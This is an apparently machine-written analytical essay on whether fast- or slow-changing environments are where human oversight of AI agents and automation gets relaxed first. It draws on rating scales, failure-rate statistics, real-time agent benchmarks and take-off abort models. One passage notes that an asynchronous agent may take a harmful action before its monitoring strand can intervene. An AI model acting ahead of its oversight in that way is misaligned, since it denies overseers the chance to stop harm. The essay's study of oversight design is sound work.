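# Environment dynamism as a predictor of where AI oversight can be relaxed first

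## What environment dynamism is and how it can be compared with oversight

Environment dynamism is how often, how fast and how much a setting changes while a system works in it. Oversight is a person's monitoring or review of that system, during its work or afterwards. Both vary widely between machines. An office lift runs all day with nobody watching it, while two pilots monitor an airliner on autopilot. People who design, license or buy such machines have to decide where a person can stop watching, and dynamism might help them predict this because it is a visible feature of the setting.

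An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions in pursuit of a goal. One agent might edit a code repository, the shared store of a program's files and their earlier versions. The files stay much the same until a programmer reads the agent's proposed change an hour or a day later, and if the change turns out badly, the programmer restores the old version. Another agent might trade shares, whose prices move while its supervisor reads the proposed order. An order that made sense when the supervisor started reading may lose money by the time they finish.

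These two examples could support opposite predictions. Oversight may be relaxed first in the repository, because so little changes there between steps. But human checks disrupt the trading agent's work more than work in the repository, so oversight of the trading agent may be relaxed sooner. A third view is that the pace of change matters little compared with how harmful a mistake would be and how easily the result can be checked. Choosing between these views requires a measure of dynamism, a measure of oversight, and a careful definition of "first".

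### The INSYTE scales

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for rating an AI system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions, including environment dynamism and oversight. Two dimensions concern the system's design (how little its engineers specified in advance, and how well it adapts), two its tasks (breadth and depth), two its environment (diversity and dynamism) and two its independence from people (from their intervention and from their oversight). Intervention, a person's action to correct, stop or take over from the system, is rated separately from oversight because a system may need very little intervention and still need frequent monitoring, for instance because the law requires it.

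| Level | Environmental dynamism | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change, or next to none, during operation | The system works only with continuous human action | A person watches continuously |
| 1 | Frequency, speed and magnitude of change all low | Adequate results need frequent human action, or the system only informs a human decision | A person makes regular checks during operation |
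| 2 | One or two of the three medium, the rest low | The best results need occasional human action, or the system directs a human decision | A person checks during operation only in exceptional cases, usually when the system asks |
| 3 | All three medium | Minimal human action, and only in extended operation | A person assesses each mission once it is over |
| 4 | One of the three high, the others low or medium | Occasional human action at most, even in extended operation | Regular audits after the fact |
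| 5 | Two or three of them high | No human action in any intended context | Audits only after an accident or incident |

Levels 3 and 4 of the intervention scale are hard to tell apart. The oversight scale has a clear break between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, somebody checks while the system is running, and from level 3, people check only afterwards. For most purposes, "relaxing oversight" means moving from the first kind of checking to the second.

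The dynamism scale combines the frequency, speed and magnitude of change into one number, so very different settings can get the same score. If each quantity can be low, medium or high, there are 27 combinations. One of them falls on level 1, six on level 2, one on level 3, twelve on level 4 and seven on level 5. Level 4 therefore covers nearly half of the combinations. A setting that changes slightly many times a minute can get a 4, and so can one that stays the same for years until a slow, enormous change transforms it. Porter and colleagues also don't give numerical values for low, medium and high. When the question is about human oversight, it makes sense to call a setting fast if it changes more quickly than a human supervisor can respond.

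Change counts towards environment dynamism only if it can affect the system's job and occurs in the part of the world that the system can perceive. Raters can still misapply this definition. In one worked example in the INSYTE paper, the dynamism level for CLARA, an assistant that telephones patients after routine surgery, is based partly on how often the developers release new versions, which is change in the product rather than in its environment. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried out the framework, and all nine in the second round could apply the dynamism scale with "some effort" or less. The questionnaire covered ease and usefulness, so it does not show whether two people would give the same system the same level.

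Porter and colleagues do not claim that a system's level on one dimension predicts its level on another. They offer the eight-axis charts of the ratings as an aid to studying how the dimensions depend on each other, and they leave that study to future work. Their closest statement to a prediction is about regulation, where they argue that a system in a high-risk sector that scores low on dynamism is less likely to cause unforeseen harm, and is more controllable, than one that scores high. Using this claim about risk to forecast where people will stop watching requires assuming that whoever grants autonomy does so according to risk. The forecast is therefore a hypothesis added to INSYTE, and only the record of actual tasks can support or refute it.

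Readers could easily read the hypothesis into the charts in the paper's worked examples. An imaginary car-parts supplier sells three driving functions, for emergency braking, motorway overtaking and handling junctions. Their dynamism levels are 2, 4 and 5, and their levels of independence from oversight are 2, 1 and 0. Adaptiveness, depth and environmental diversity also run 2, 4 and 5, so although this inverse order fits the idea that calm settings come first, it supports dynamism no better than it supports any of those. The paper also attributes the junction function's zero partly to the fact that its developers are still testing it.

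A second example, a robot that inspects solar farms, shows a different pattern. Three of its four versions have a dynamism level of 5, but their independence from oversight is 1, 3 and 5. The versions at 1 and 3 have the same functions and surroundings, but the one at 3 adds safety margins, fallback procedures for hazards, and a way to call for help. The authors chose the levels in both examples to illustrate a method, so neither example is evidence about how oversight develops. The robot does at least show that a fast-changing setting and an absent supervisor are compatible on these scales.

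### Speed and predictability

A more serious gap in the dynamism scale is that frequency, speed and magnitude do not capture predictability, meaning how far someone can foresee the next change from past data or known rules. In a four-stroke petrol engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder needs a spark 25 times a second, and the right moment depends on the position of a moving piston. This high frequency and speed put ignition at level 5, yet the motion is so regular that for decades a purely mechanical distributor timed the spark, with no computer and nobody watching. A share price in the seconds after surprising news is also at level 5, but nobody can predict its next value.

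INSYTE includes foresight in its adaptiveness dimension. At levels 3 and 4, a system handles foreseen types of change, and at level 5 it also handles unforeseen ones. But adaptiveness is a property of the system, so its rating cannot be used to describe the environment. A machine built to handle unforeseen changes keeps its high rating in an environment where none occur.

Scholars of organisations ran into this problem decades ago, when studying firms rather than machines. Much of their work starts from Duncan's *Characteristics of organizational environments and perceived environmental uncertainty* (1972). His model, which EBSCO lists among the dominant ones in the field, sorts environments from simple to complex and from static to dynamic. Sund, in *Perceived trends and uncertainty in the hotel industry*, reads Duncan as treating dynamism as one of the things that determine uncertainty,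 though people sometimes credit Duncan with defining dynamism as unpredictable change. In the account that *Structural Contingency Revisited* draws partly from Duncan, uncertainty exists when decision makers lack information about their environment and have difficulty predicting changes in it. On this view, a firm could face a lot of change but little uncertainty if the change followed a pattern.

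Later usage combined rate of change and unpredictability. The Managing Research Library's *dynamism* page defines the term as "the rate and unpredictability of technical change" and credits Dess and Beard (1984) and Miller (1987). Under this definition, it is unclear whether a petrol engine counts as dynamic, because it changes extremely fast but almost entirely predictably. *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Organizational Environment* (Sharfman and Dean, 1991) found theoretical omissions in how Dess and Beard had measured the environment and proposed revised measures. *Unpacking Environmental Dynamism* (Howell, Jena and colleagues, 2016) divided the concept into five related but distinct dimensions (velocity, ambiguity, complexity, unpredictability and slack), treating velocity and unpredictability separately.

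Organisation theorists have tended to use one word for both speed and predictability, whereas INSYTE includes speed but not predictability. It is tidiest to reserve "dynamism" for INSYTE's three quantities and rate predictability separately. Settings can then be sorted into four kinds, according to whether they are fast or slow and predictable or unpredictable.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
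| **Fast** | The piston in a running engine | A share price just after surprising news |
| **Slow** | The tide at a harbour gate | The law on a disputed point while an appeal is pending |

Speed limits what a supervisor can do by shortening the time window, which runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when acting still helps. Unpredictability limits what an engineer can do beforehand, because nobody can write and test a response to a change that nobody foresaw. The harbour gate is easy on both counts. The pending appeal leaves a lawyer weeks to read the judgment but gives a programmer very little information for preparing a response in advance. On INSYTE's scale, a court ruling of that kind (rare, slow and very large in effect) would get a 4 and the engine a 5. By score alone, the engine is more dynamic, yet people handed it over to a mechanism long ago.

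### Levels of automation and the operating domain

An older scale for measuring oversight comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose study of remotely steered underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation that engineers still use. In the wording now common, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. At level 7 the computer always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports on request, at level 9 it reports only if its own rules call for it, and at level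 10 it ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for autonomy, meaning a system's permission and ability to act without a person's approval or help. From level 6 up, the system no longer waits for approval, so an action goes ahead if the supervisor stays silent. The veto at level 6 is less useful in faster settings because the supervisor has less time to object. A trading system that allows half a second for objections is nominally at level 6 but effectively at level 7.

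One weakness of the ladder as a tool for comparison is that its lower part measures who decides, while its upper part measures who knows. INSYTE avoids this mixture by using separate scales for intervention and oversight. Level numbers also cannot be compared between industries that have each drawn up their own ladder. Porter and colleagues note that a level 3 car has a person ready to take over, whereas a level 3 ship, in one maritime scheme, does not.

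A level on any of these scales is meaningful only alongside the conditions under which it applies. The operating domain, which car engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of stated conditions under which a system may run without a person, such as certain roads, speeds, hours or kinds of weather. In INSYTE, the top level of independence from intervention requires that nobody steps in across all *intended* contexts, and the developer chooses which contexts are intended. A shuttle that moves slowly along a single fenced track can therefore score 5, while a car that handles a whole city but needs a person once a month scores 4.

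The domain also complicates any test of dynamism as a predictor. Porter and colleagues list reducing the intended dynamism and changing human oversight among the ways to lower a system's risk. An owner who wants to withdraw the supervisor may fence off the track first. Anyone who then measures the setting will find it calm and may conclude that the calm led to autonomy, when the owner created it in order to allow autonomy. Rating the setting twice, once as it was before anybody restricted it and once inside the domain, avoids this mistake.

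### What "first" means, and for what

A claim that a task lost its human supervisor first could refer to the date when an operator or regulator let a machine do the task without human approval in ordinary service, rather than in a trial. It could also refer to how much the machine was permitted to do, which may range from one phase of the task in good weather to the whole task in all conditions, or to whether anyone still monitors it. A task can rank differently on these measures. For example, the autopilot was introduced early, but pilots still monitor it.

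CLARA, the telephone assistant, shows that independence from intervention and independence from oversight can differ within a single product. Its first three versions score 4 on independence from intervention, because no clinician steps in during a call, but only 2 on independence from oversight, because regulation requires regular clinical review. The fourth version can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine. With those powers, its independence from intervention rises to 5 and its independence from oversight falls to 1, so it is more autonomous by one measure and less by the other. The 5 seems generous, since clinicians still sign off the follow-up actions where regulation requires it. INSYTE's ratings describe a system at one moment, so they can't establish the order of events, which has to come from history.

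The comparison should be made between tasks rather than industries, because automation can differ widely within one industry. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes autopilots and flight management systems as long established in aircraft. Nothing at that level of automation had yet reached air traffic controllers' workstations, where decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were only beginning to appear. A single figure for aviation could not describe both jobs. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) likewise defines the level of automation for a given task. On the railway, setting a route (choosing and locking a train's path through the points) and driving the train along it are separate tasks with different surroundings and histories.

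Comparing tasks within one industry is also more likely to show the effect of dynamism than comparing whole industries. Industries differ in their laws, finances and tolerance of accidents, and any of these could explain why one automated before another. Two tasks in the same industry share most of that background. However, the boundaries of each task need to be drawn carefully. One of INSYTE's evaluators was unsure whether the user of a clinical decision aid counted as part of the system, and the same doubt arises over a pilot or a signaller. Each task also needs a start and an end. A landing takes a few minutes of a flight that may last ten hours, and its dynamism depends on the wind and traffic around the runway in those minutes, however smooth the cruise was.

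## The case for relaxing oversight in calm settings first

People usually stop watching a system because its record is good. A good record predicts future performance only while the conditions behind it last, and they last longer in a calm setting. An operator there can gather more evidence before it goes out of date, which makes a better case for relaxing oversight. Another reason to begin in calm settings is that AI agents built on language models still do badly when things change while they reason.

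### How long test evidence stays valid

Suppose a system fails each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A long run without failures would be very unlikely if p were high, so such a run is evidence that p is low. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would give the run less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining p, called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

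Suppose an AI agent processes 200 supplier invoices a day, and every T days something changes, such as a tax rule or the suppliers' billing software. Results from before a change no longer predict how the agent will perform after it, so n includes only the invoices since the last change and is at most 200 × T. If conditions change every 30 days, the operator can collect at most 6,000 relevant results, and the bound never gets better than about 1 in 2,000. If they change every 300 days, the maximum rises to 60,000 results and the best possible bound improves to about 1 in 20,000.

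In practice the difference can be much bigger than that factor of ten. An operator who will tolerate at most 1 failure in 2,000 needs to see the agent process 6,000 invoices without a failure, which takes 30 days. If conditions shift every 30 days, the results stop applying on the day the test finishes, so somebody has to watch the agent permanently. If conditions shift every 300 days, the operator can stop watching after 30 days and leave the agent unsupervised for the remaining 270. For an agent that does r tasks a day, with a tolerated failure rate of b and conditions that shift every T days, the share of time without a supervisor is at most 1 − 3/(brT), or zero if that is negative.

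However, r and T count equally in this formula, so a high volume of results can make up for a volatile setting. An agent that handles 2,000 invoices a day collects 60,000 results in a month, as many as the quieter agent collects in 300 days. A calm setting where little happens can produce too few results to justify relaxing oversight. A storm barrier that closes twice a year closes only 20 times in a decade, and even if all 20 closures go well, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

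T measures how long the pattern of cases stays the same, regardless of how quickly individual cases occur. The argument therefore supports relaxing oversight first in settings whose rules stay the same. Many of these settings are slow, but a fast one such as the petrol engine would also qualify, because a test of its ignition stays valid for years.

### What breaks the calculation

The bounds of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000 are close to the best the operator could hope for. They depend on assumptions that often fail in real work, and the table gives the bound when one of them does.

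| | Shift every 30 days | Shift every 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The record contains one failure | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 13,000 |
| The reviewer notices only half of the failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Invoices come in batches of 20 that succeed or fail together | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The developer replaces the AI model every 60 days | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

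Batches do the most to reduce the number of independent trials. Twenty invoices from one supplier share a layout, so an agent that misreads one of them will probably misread them all. Each batch of twenty then counts as a single trial, and 200 invoices a day amount to ten trials.

Replacing the model hurts only the calm setting, and it may be the most awkward problem for AI agents in particular. A new model is a new system, so the count starts again even if the environment hasn't changed, and the calm setting's advantage shrinks from tenfold to twofold. The operator can refuse the update, but then must keep using an older and probably weaker model.

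Some other assumptions are harder to quantify. The operator has to count mistakes that the reviewer corrects before payment as failures, since nobody will correct them once the reviewer is withdrawn. The operator also has to notice when conditions change. Withdrawing the reviewer can itself change them, because a dishonest supplier who learns that nobody reads the invoices has a reason to send false ones.

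A new tax rate does not affect how well the agent reads dates and totals, so it is too pessimistic to assume that a shift makes all earlier evidence useless. The more evidence remains valid, the less the frequency of shifts matters, and the weaker the case for relaxing oversight in calm settings first.

### How AI agents perform when the setting changes while they reason

The invoice calculation concerns changes over weeks or months, but a setting can also change within one task, in the seconds or minutes between when an agent looks at it and when it acts. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, point out that coding and most computer use are naturally static on this shorter timescale, and that developers train agents in settings that stay frozen until the agent acts. Several groups have now tested what happens when the setting keeps changing before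 the agent acts.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep updating whether or not the agent has chosen a move. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it shares a kitchen with a scripted partner. If the agent has not chosen a move by the next update, the game applies a default, such as carrying straight on. The researchers measured time in tokens, the fragments of text a model generates, so that differences in hardware would not affect the results. The games updated every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, and scores ran from 0 to 1.

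A planning agent using DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, with no limit on reasoning time, scored 0.92 at the slowest setting and 0.05 at the fastest. Game speed did not affect a reactive agent using DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. The researchers' own design, AgileThinker, runs both kinds of model at once and gives the fast one access to the slow one's unfinished reasoning. It held up better, dropping from 0.90 to 0.58 as the games sped up and from 0.88 to 0.50 as they got harder.

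An environment can change too fast for an agent but slowly enough for a person to supervise. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, with the games updating every six minutes, the planning agent still scored only 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 in the three games. A person could easily supervise a game at that pace, so oversight was both necessary and practical, as the calm-first view requires.

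Predictability also mattered. In one variant, R1 wrote a short program to choose the moves. When the game updated every 8,000 tokens, this approach scored 0.70 in Freeway, where the cars move at constant speeds, compared with 0.23 for R1's ordinary plans. It scored only 0.18 in Snake and 0.37 in Overcooked. The researchers attributed this to Freeway having a simple algorithmic solution, which the other two games lack.

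Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) made 100 small visual games that they could run live, slow down or pause, which let them compare results on the same tasks at different speeds. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games live, 48% when they ran 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when they paused for each action. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% live. Setting Astra to reason harder raised its score by eight points on versions of the games that did not require quick reactions, but by only one point on the live games, presumably because the extra reasoning took extra time.

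The design isolates speed very well, but it provides little evidence about fast settings in general. The auditing step rejected games with shortcuts, such as periodic motion, that would have let an agent work out its moves in advance. The remaining games were fast and hard to predict, and an agent might do much better on a fast but regular system such as an engine.

Speed alone is not enough in settings that keep changing. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. When the games paused for the models to respond, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51, and none of the 13 models tested averaged more than 16.62.

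Whether a human supervisor would do better than an AI agent apparently depends on the job. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 27 people 50 timed tasks. Some were games and others took place on simulated websites, such as winning a live auction without going over a price cap. People succeeded in 72.0% of attempts at the games, against 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks they succeeded in 7.3%, against 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suggest that people needed time to understand unfamiliar rules, and a supervisor who did the job every day would surely beat 7.3%. Still, slowing down an agent so that a person can check its bids could easily lose the auction.

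Most of this evidence comes from games and from tasks chosen because delay is harmful in them. Ordinary office work changes more gently. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which messages and other events arrive mid-task. One task was to ask colleagues who would order a cab, and to order it if nobody replied within three minutes. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 0.0% on such time-sensitive tasks at high reasoning effort, and 34.4% when its reasoning took up no simulated time. On tasks that required it to change its plan after an event, such as a friend proposing a different time, it scored 40.4%, compared with 69.2% on plain sequences of actions. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that change makes work harder even without a tight deadline.

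Even a code repository is calm only while nothing else is editing it. In Zeng, Ou and colleagues' *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent assigns parts of a job to subagents and receives their reports while it works. In one example, a subagent reports that the tests pass, and another then changes the code. The first report is now out of date, but no message marks it as outdated. The invoice operator faced the same problem, but here it arises within minutes. Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100 on how they handled such reports. They completed 26.0% of the tasks when reports arrived one by one, and 29.7% when all the reports arrived together at the end. The timing of the reports therefore hurt performance somewhat, but the agents failed most of the tasks either way.

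### Partial remedies

Part of the trouble is that agents act on old observations. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action "stale" if it was valid when the agent generated it but a change in the screen has since made it invalid. In one test in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), letting new information alter a pending decision raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 0% to between 99% and 100%.

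Training also helps. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. New observations entered its reasoning as they appeared, and the games sped up during training. Averaged over several speeds, the model beat the best agent trained without a running clock by 33% on familiar tasks and 55% on new ones. On a Frogger task it had not trained on, with an update every 50 tokens, it won 69.3% of games. The same model trained on games that paused while it reasoned won none, because a car always hit it before it moved. A version that had to answer within a fixed number of tokens always moved in time but won only 24.2%, since it often chose a bad move. The researchers tested one small model on two grid games, and their method requires slowing the environment down during training, which is rarely possible outside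 a simulation.

In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) run several strands of one model side by side, without extra training, so that one strand can read new input while another reasons. They tested this design on 34 tasks that involved spotting faults in a live stream of computer logs. An ordinary agent that read everything before answering was right 61.8% of the time. The new design was right 55.9% of the time and used less than half as many steps of computation. The difference in accuracy is two tasks out of 34, so it could well be chance. More worryingly, both kinds of agent needed an instruction to concentrate on resource problems. Without it, one model spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. They also warn that such an agent may take a harmful action before its slower monitoring strand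 can intervene.

Another remedy is to move the fast part of the job out of the model. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, its score on the live games rose from 9% to 31%. In one game, it had to type a code on a keyboard whose keys kept moving, so it wrote a script that found and clicked each key within 200 milliseconds. Pan and colleagues instead had a slow model study the quick model's failures between games and write instructions for it, which raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19.

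These gains came within about a year, so agents' weakness in fast settings seems a poor basis for a long-term forecast. The 3/n calculation is a more durable basis, because an operator still has to collect results before the conditions that produced them change, however quickly the agent reacts.

### Rare events in calm settings

A setting can look calm only because nothing unusual has happened yet. Suppose an agent processes 200 invoices a day, and on one day in 1,000, on average, a fault garbles every invoice and the agent gets them all wrong. Its long-run failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000. Yet 300 days will pass without such a fault 74% of the time, and an operator with 60,000 clean results would then claim a failure rate below 1 in 20,000. That claim wrongly treats the invoices as independent. Counted in days, the record contains only 300 trials and supports only the claim that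 fewer than 1 day in 100 goes wrong.

Waiting for more evidence won't solve this. The operator would need about 30 garbled days without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one in ten such days, and collecting them would take around 80 years.

A defender of the calm-first view can reply that volatile settings have rare events too, and that the operator there has less clean data about everything else. Engineers can also stage the rare events they have thought of, for example by feeding the agent garbled invoices. For the ones they have not thought of, they can have the agent stop and call a person whenever its input looks unfamiliar. That should work better in a calm setting, because an odd invoice stands out more when the others all look alike. It does require a safe way to stop, which many machines lack, although an unpaid invoice can usually wait until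 morning.

Even after this reply, the volatile setting has one real advantage, which is that the operator sees the agent go through more shifts. If conditions shift every 30 days, a 300-day record covers about ten shifts. Coming through all ten is some evidence that the agent copes with change, but it is weak evidence, since the upper bound on the agent's chance of failing at the next shift is still 26%. In the calm setting, the operator has seen at most one shift.

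### Inattentive supervisors

Reviewers also pay less attention in calm settings, because they rarely find mistakes. If the agent fails once in 20,000 invoices, a reviewer who checks 200 a day sees a mistake about once in 100 days. Few people still read the last invoice of the day closely after three months without finding anything. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the effect in the 1940s, when he had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

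Inattention is some reason to withdraw the supervisor, since somebody who approves everything protects nobody. But it also makes the clean record weaker evidence, because a reviewer who has stopped reading also stops finding failures. If they notice one failure in ten, 60,000 apparently clean invoices support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 2,000, the same as an attentive reviewer could reach in the setting that shifts every month. The calm setting would then have lost its whole advantage, and a reader of the record could not tell.

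A better answer is to measure the reviewer's attention. The operator can plant 50 false invoices among the real ones, and if the reviewer catches only five, the operator should multiply the bound by ten. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. Planted errors also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. But the planted errors need to resemble the agent's own mistakes, because a reviewer who catches every crude forgery may still miss the kind of mistake the agent makes.

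## The case that fast settings lose human control first

The opposite view is that fast settings lose human control first. Some settings change so quickly that even the most attentive reviewer's approval or correction would always come too late to prevent damage. The machine then has to act alone, however unpredictable the setting is. On this view, calm settings keep human control longest because decisions there can wait for a person.

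In ship defence, for example, the US Navy's Aegis combat system can run under full manual control, prepare a weapon automatically and leave the operator to press the fire button, or defend the ship with no operator involved. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains that the third mode exists because an operator may not have time to complete the necessary actions. Attackers try to be unpredictable and firing a weapon is irreversible, so under the calm-first view this job should be among the last to lose its supervisor.

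In a fast setting, people lose the ability to intervene but can still study the records afterwards. A system like this could therefore score 5 for independence from intervention on INSYTE's scales and only 3 for independence from oversight.

### The time-window condition

For a person's intervention to work, the time they take to detect the trouble, understand it (which includes deciding what to do) and act must fit inside the time window:

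detection time + understanding time + action time ≤ time window

Understanding the situation is often what takes a human supervisor the most time. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise automated plants, Bainbridge (1983) notes that operators may arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has just been summoned by an alarm hasn't had that time, and can either act quickly on very little information or act well but too late.

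The time required and the time available both vary from one occasion to the next. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2022 method for estimating human error, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, therefore treats both as probability distributions. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) warns that single estimates can hide risks from differences between crews. Suppose a crew needs 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, and has a window of 30 seconds. On average the crew has 10 seconds to spare, but if its times follow a normal distribution, it will be late about 5% of the time. If the window also varies, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the crew will be late about 10% of the time.

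AI agents failed most of Aggarwal and Welleck's live games, so a setting that is too fast for a human supervisor may also be too fast for an AI agent. On the fast-first view, some machine will act alone in such settings, but it may well be a simple mechanism or a script rather than an AI agent.

### Who should decide whether to abort a take-off

Inagaki's model of rejected take-offs covers a case where the time available for a human to decide is only just too short. An engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, and somebody has to decide whether to stop or take off anyway. The standard rule uses a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing.

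The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. Inagaki's model starts from an engine-failure alert and compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does. It assumes that the sensor sometimes gives false alerts and that the pilot may misjudge the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or may hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances.

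Inagaki proved that under these assumptions neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation. Intuitively, a second's hesitation early in the run uses up a little runway and gives the pilot a chance to recognise a false alert. If the pilot hesitates for a second just before V1, braking may start above V1, with too little runway left to stop.

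This result contradicts a principle of human-centred automation, which holds that a human operator must always be the final authority. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the principle permits levels up to 5, where the computer waits for approval, and rules out level 6 and above. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse's reply that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for managing the aid. Anyone with time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the job without it. Inagaki concludes that designers shouldn't assume human final authority "at all times and for every occasion" without careful analysis.

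A defender of the principle could try to help the pilot decide faster instead. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki's analysis suggests replacing it with a display that reads "Go" or "Abort". But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested improved displays, decisions were less accurate with the displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

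The proof is about who *should* have authority, given a pilot who may hesitate and a computer that does not. It doesn't show that any regulator has followed it. Experiments on who should switch automation on are mixed. In one that Inagaki reviews, people managed a resource task more efficiently if they chose when to hand over a tracking task. In another, letting the computer choose seemed more beneficial than letting people choose when their workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly, which fits the time-window argument.

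### Warning a person or acting for them

A machine that detects danger could warn the person instead of acting itself. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares the two options for a driver who has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer correctly detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. A warning prevents it only if the driver also responds in time. With invented accuracy figures of 95% and 98% for the two detections, automatic braking works 93% of the time. If drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings, warning them works 65% of the time.

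Mistakes are worse when the machine acts, though. A needless warning is annoying, but needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. The computer can make fewer such mistakes by waiting for more data. Automatic braking loses little by waiting while there is still room to stop, but a warned driver would need those seconds to respond. Short windows therefore favour automatic action even when the computer needs time to be sure. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) gives windows of 15 to 35 seconds for collision advisories in aircraft and just a few seconds for a collision warning in a car.

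People accept some kinds of takeover more readily than others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to let the car block a dangerous lane change, even though blocking prevented accidents better than warnings did and the simulated computer made no errors. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people more easily accept a machine doing what they failed to do than one forbidding what they want to do. If that is right, two equally fast tasks could lose human control at different times.

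### The expected-value test

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a general way to choose between a person and a machine. It compares the expected cost of each one's mistakes, using five kinds of quantity:

- **p**, the prior chance that a case is a real failure
- **h** and **H**, the hit rates of the person and the machine, meaning the share of real failures to which each responds correctly
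- **f** and **F**, their false-alarm rates, meaning the share of harmless cases in which each responds as if there were a failure
- **M**, the cost of missing a failure, compared with catching it
- **A**, the cost of a false alarm, compared with correctly doing nothing

The person's expected cost per case is p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)fA. The machine's is p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FA. Subtracting one from the other shows that the machine is cheaper when

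p(H − h)M > (1 − p)(F − f)A

The left side is the value of the extra failures the machine catches, and the right side is the loss from its extra false alarms. The comparison would be meaningless without the right side because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker that rejected everything would catch every error. The time window affects the comparison through the hit rates, since a late response counts as a miss.

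Suppose a company flags suspicious logins, and 1 in 100 of them is a real break-in. Missing a break-in costs £50,000, and locking an innocent user's account costs £200. The time a security analyst takes to judge a login is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The analyst recognises 95% of break-ins and wrongly locks 2% of innocent accounts. A program responds at once, recognises 90% of break-ins of a familiar kind, and wrongly locks 5% of innocent accounts. The table gives the cost per 1,000 flagged logins.

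| Time until the intruder copies the data | Kind of attack | Analyst's hit rate | Program's hit rate | Analyst's cost | Program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Familiar | 95% | 90% | £29,000 | £60,000 |
| One minute | Familiar | 47.5% | 90% | £266,000 | £60,000 |
| One minute | New | 47.5% | 40% | £266,000 | £310,000 |
| Ten seconds | New | 0.6% | 40% | £501,000 | £310,000 |

With ten minutes available, the analyst is always in time and does better than the program. With one minute, the analyst is late half the time, which halves their hit rate, and the program costs much less. The two cost the same with about 90 seconds. The program's judgement is the same in each case, so shortening the window is enough to make it the better choice.

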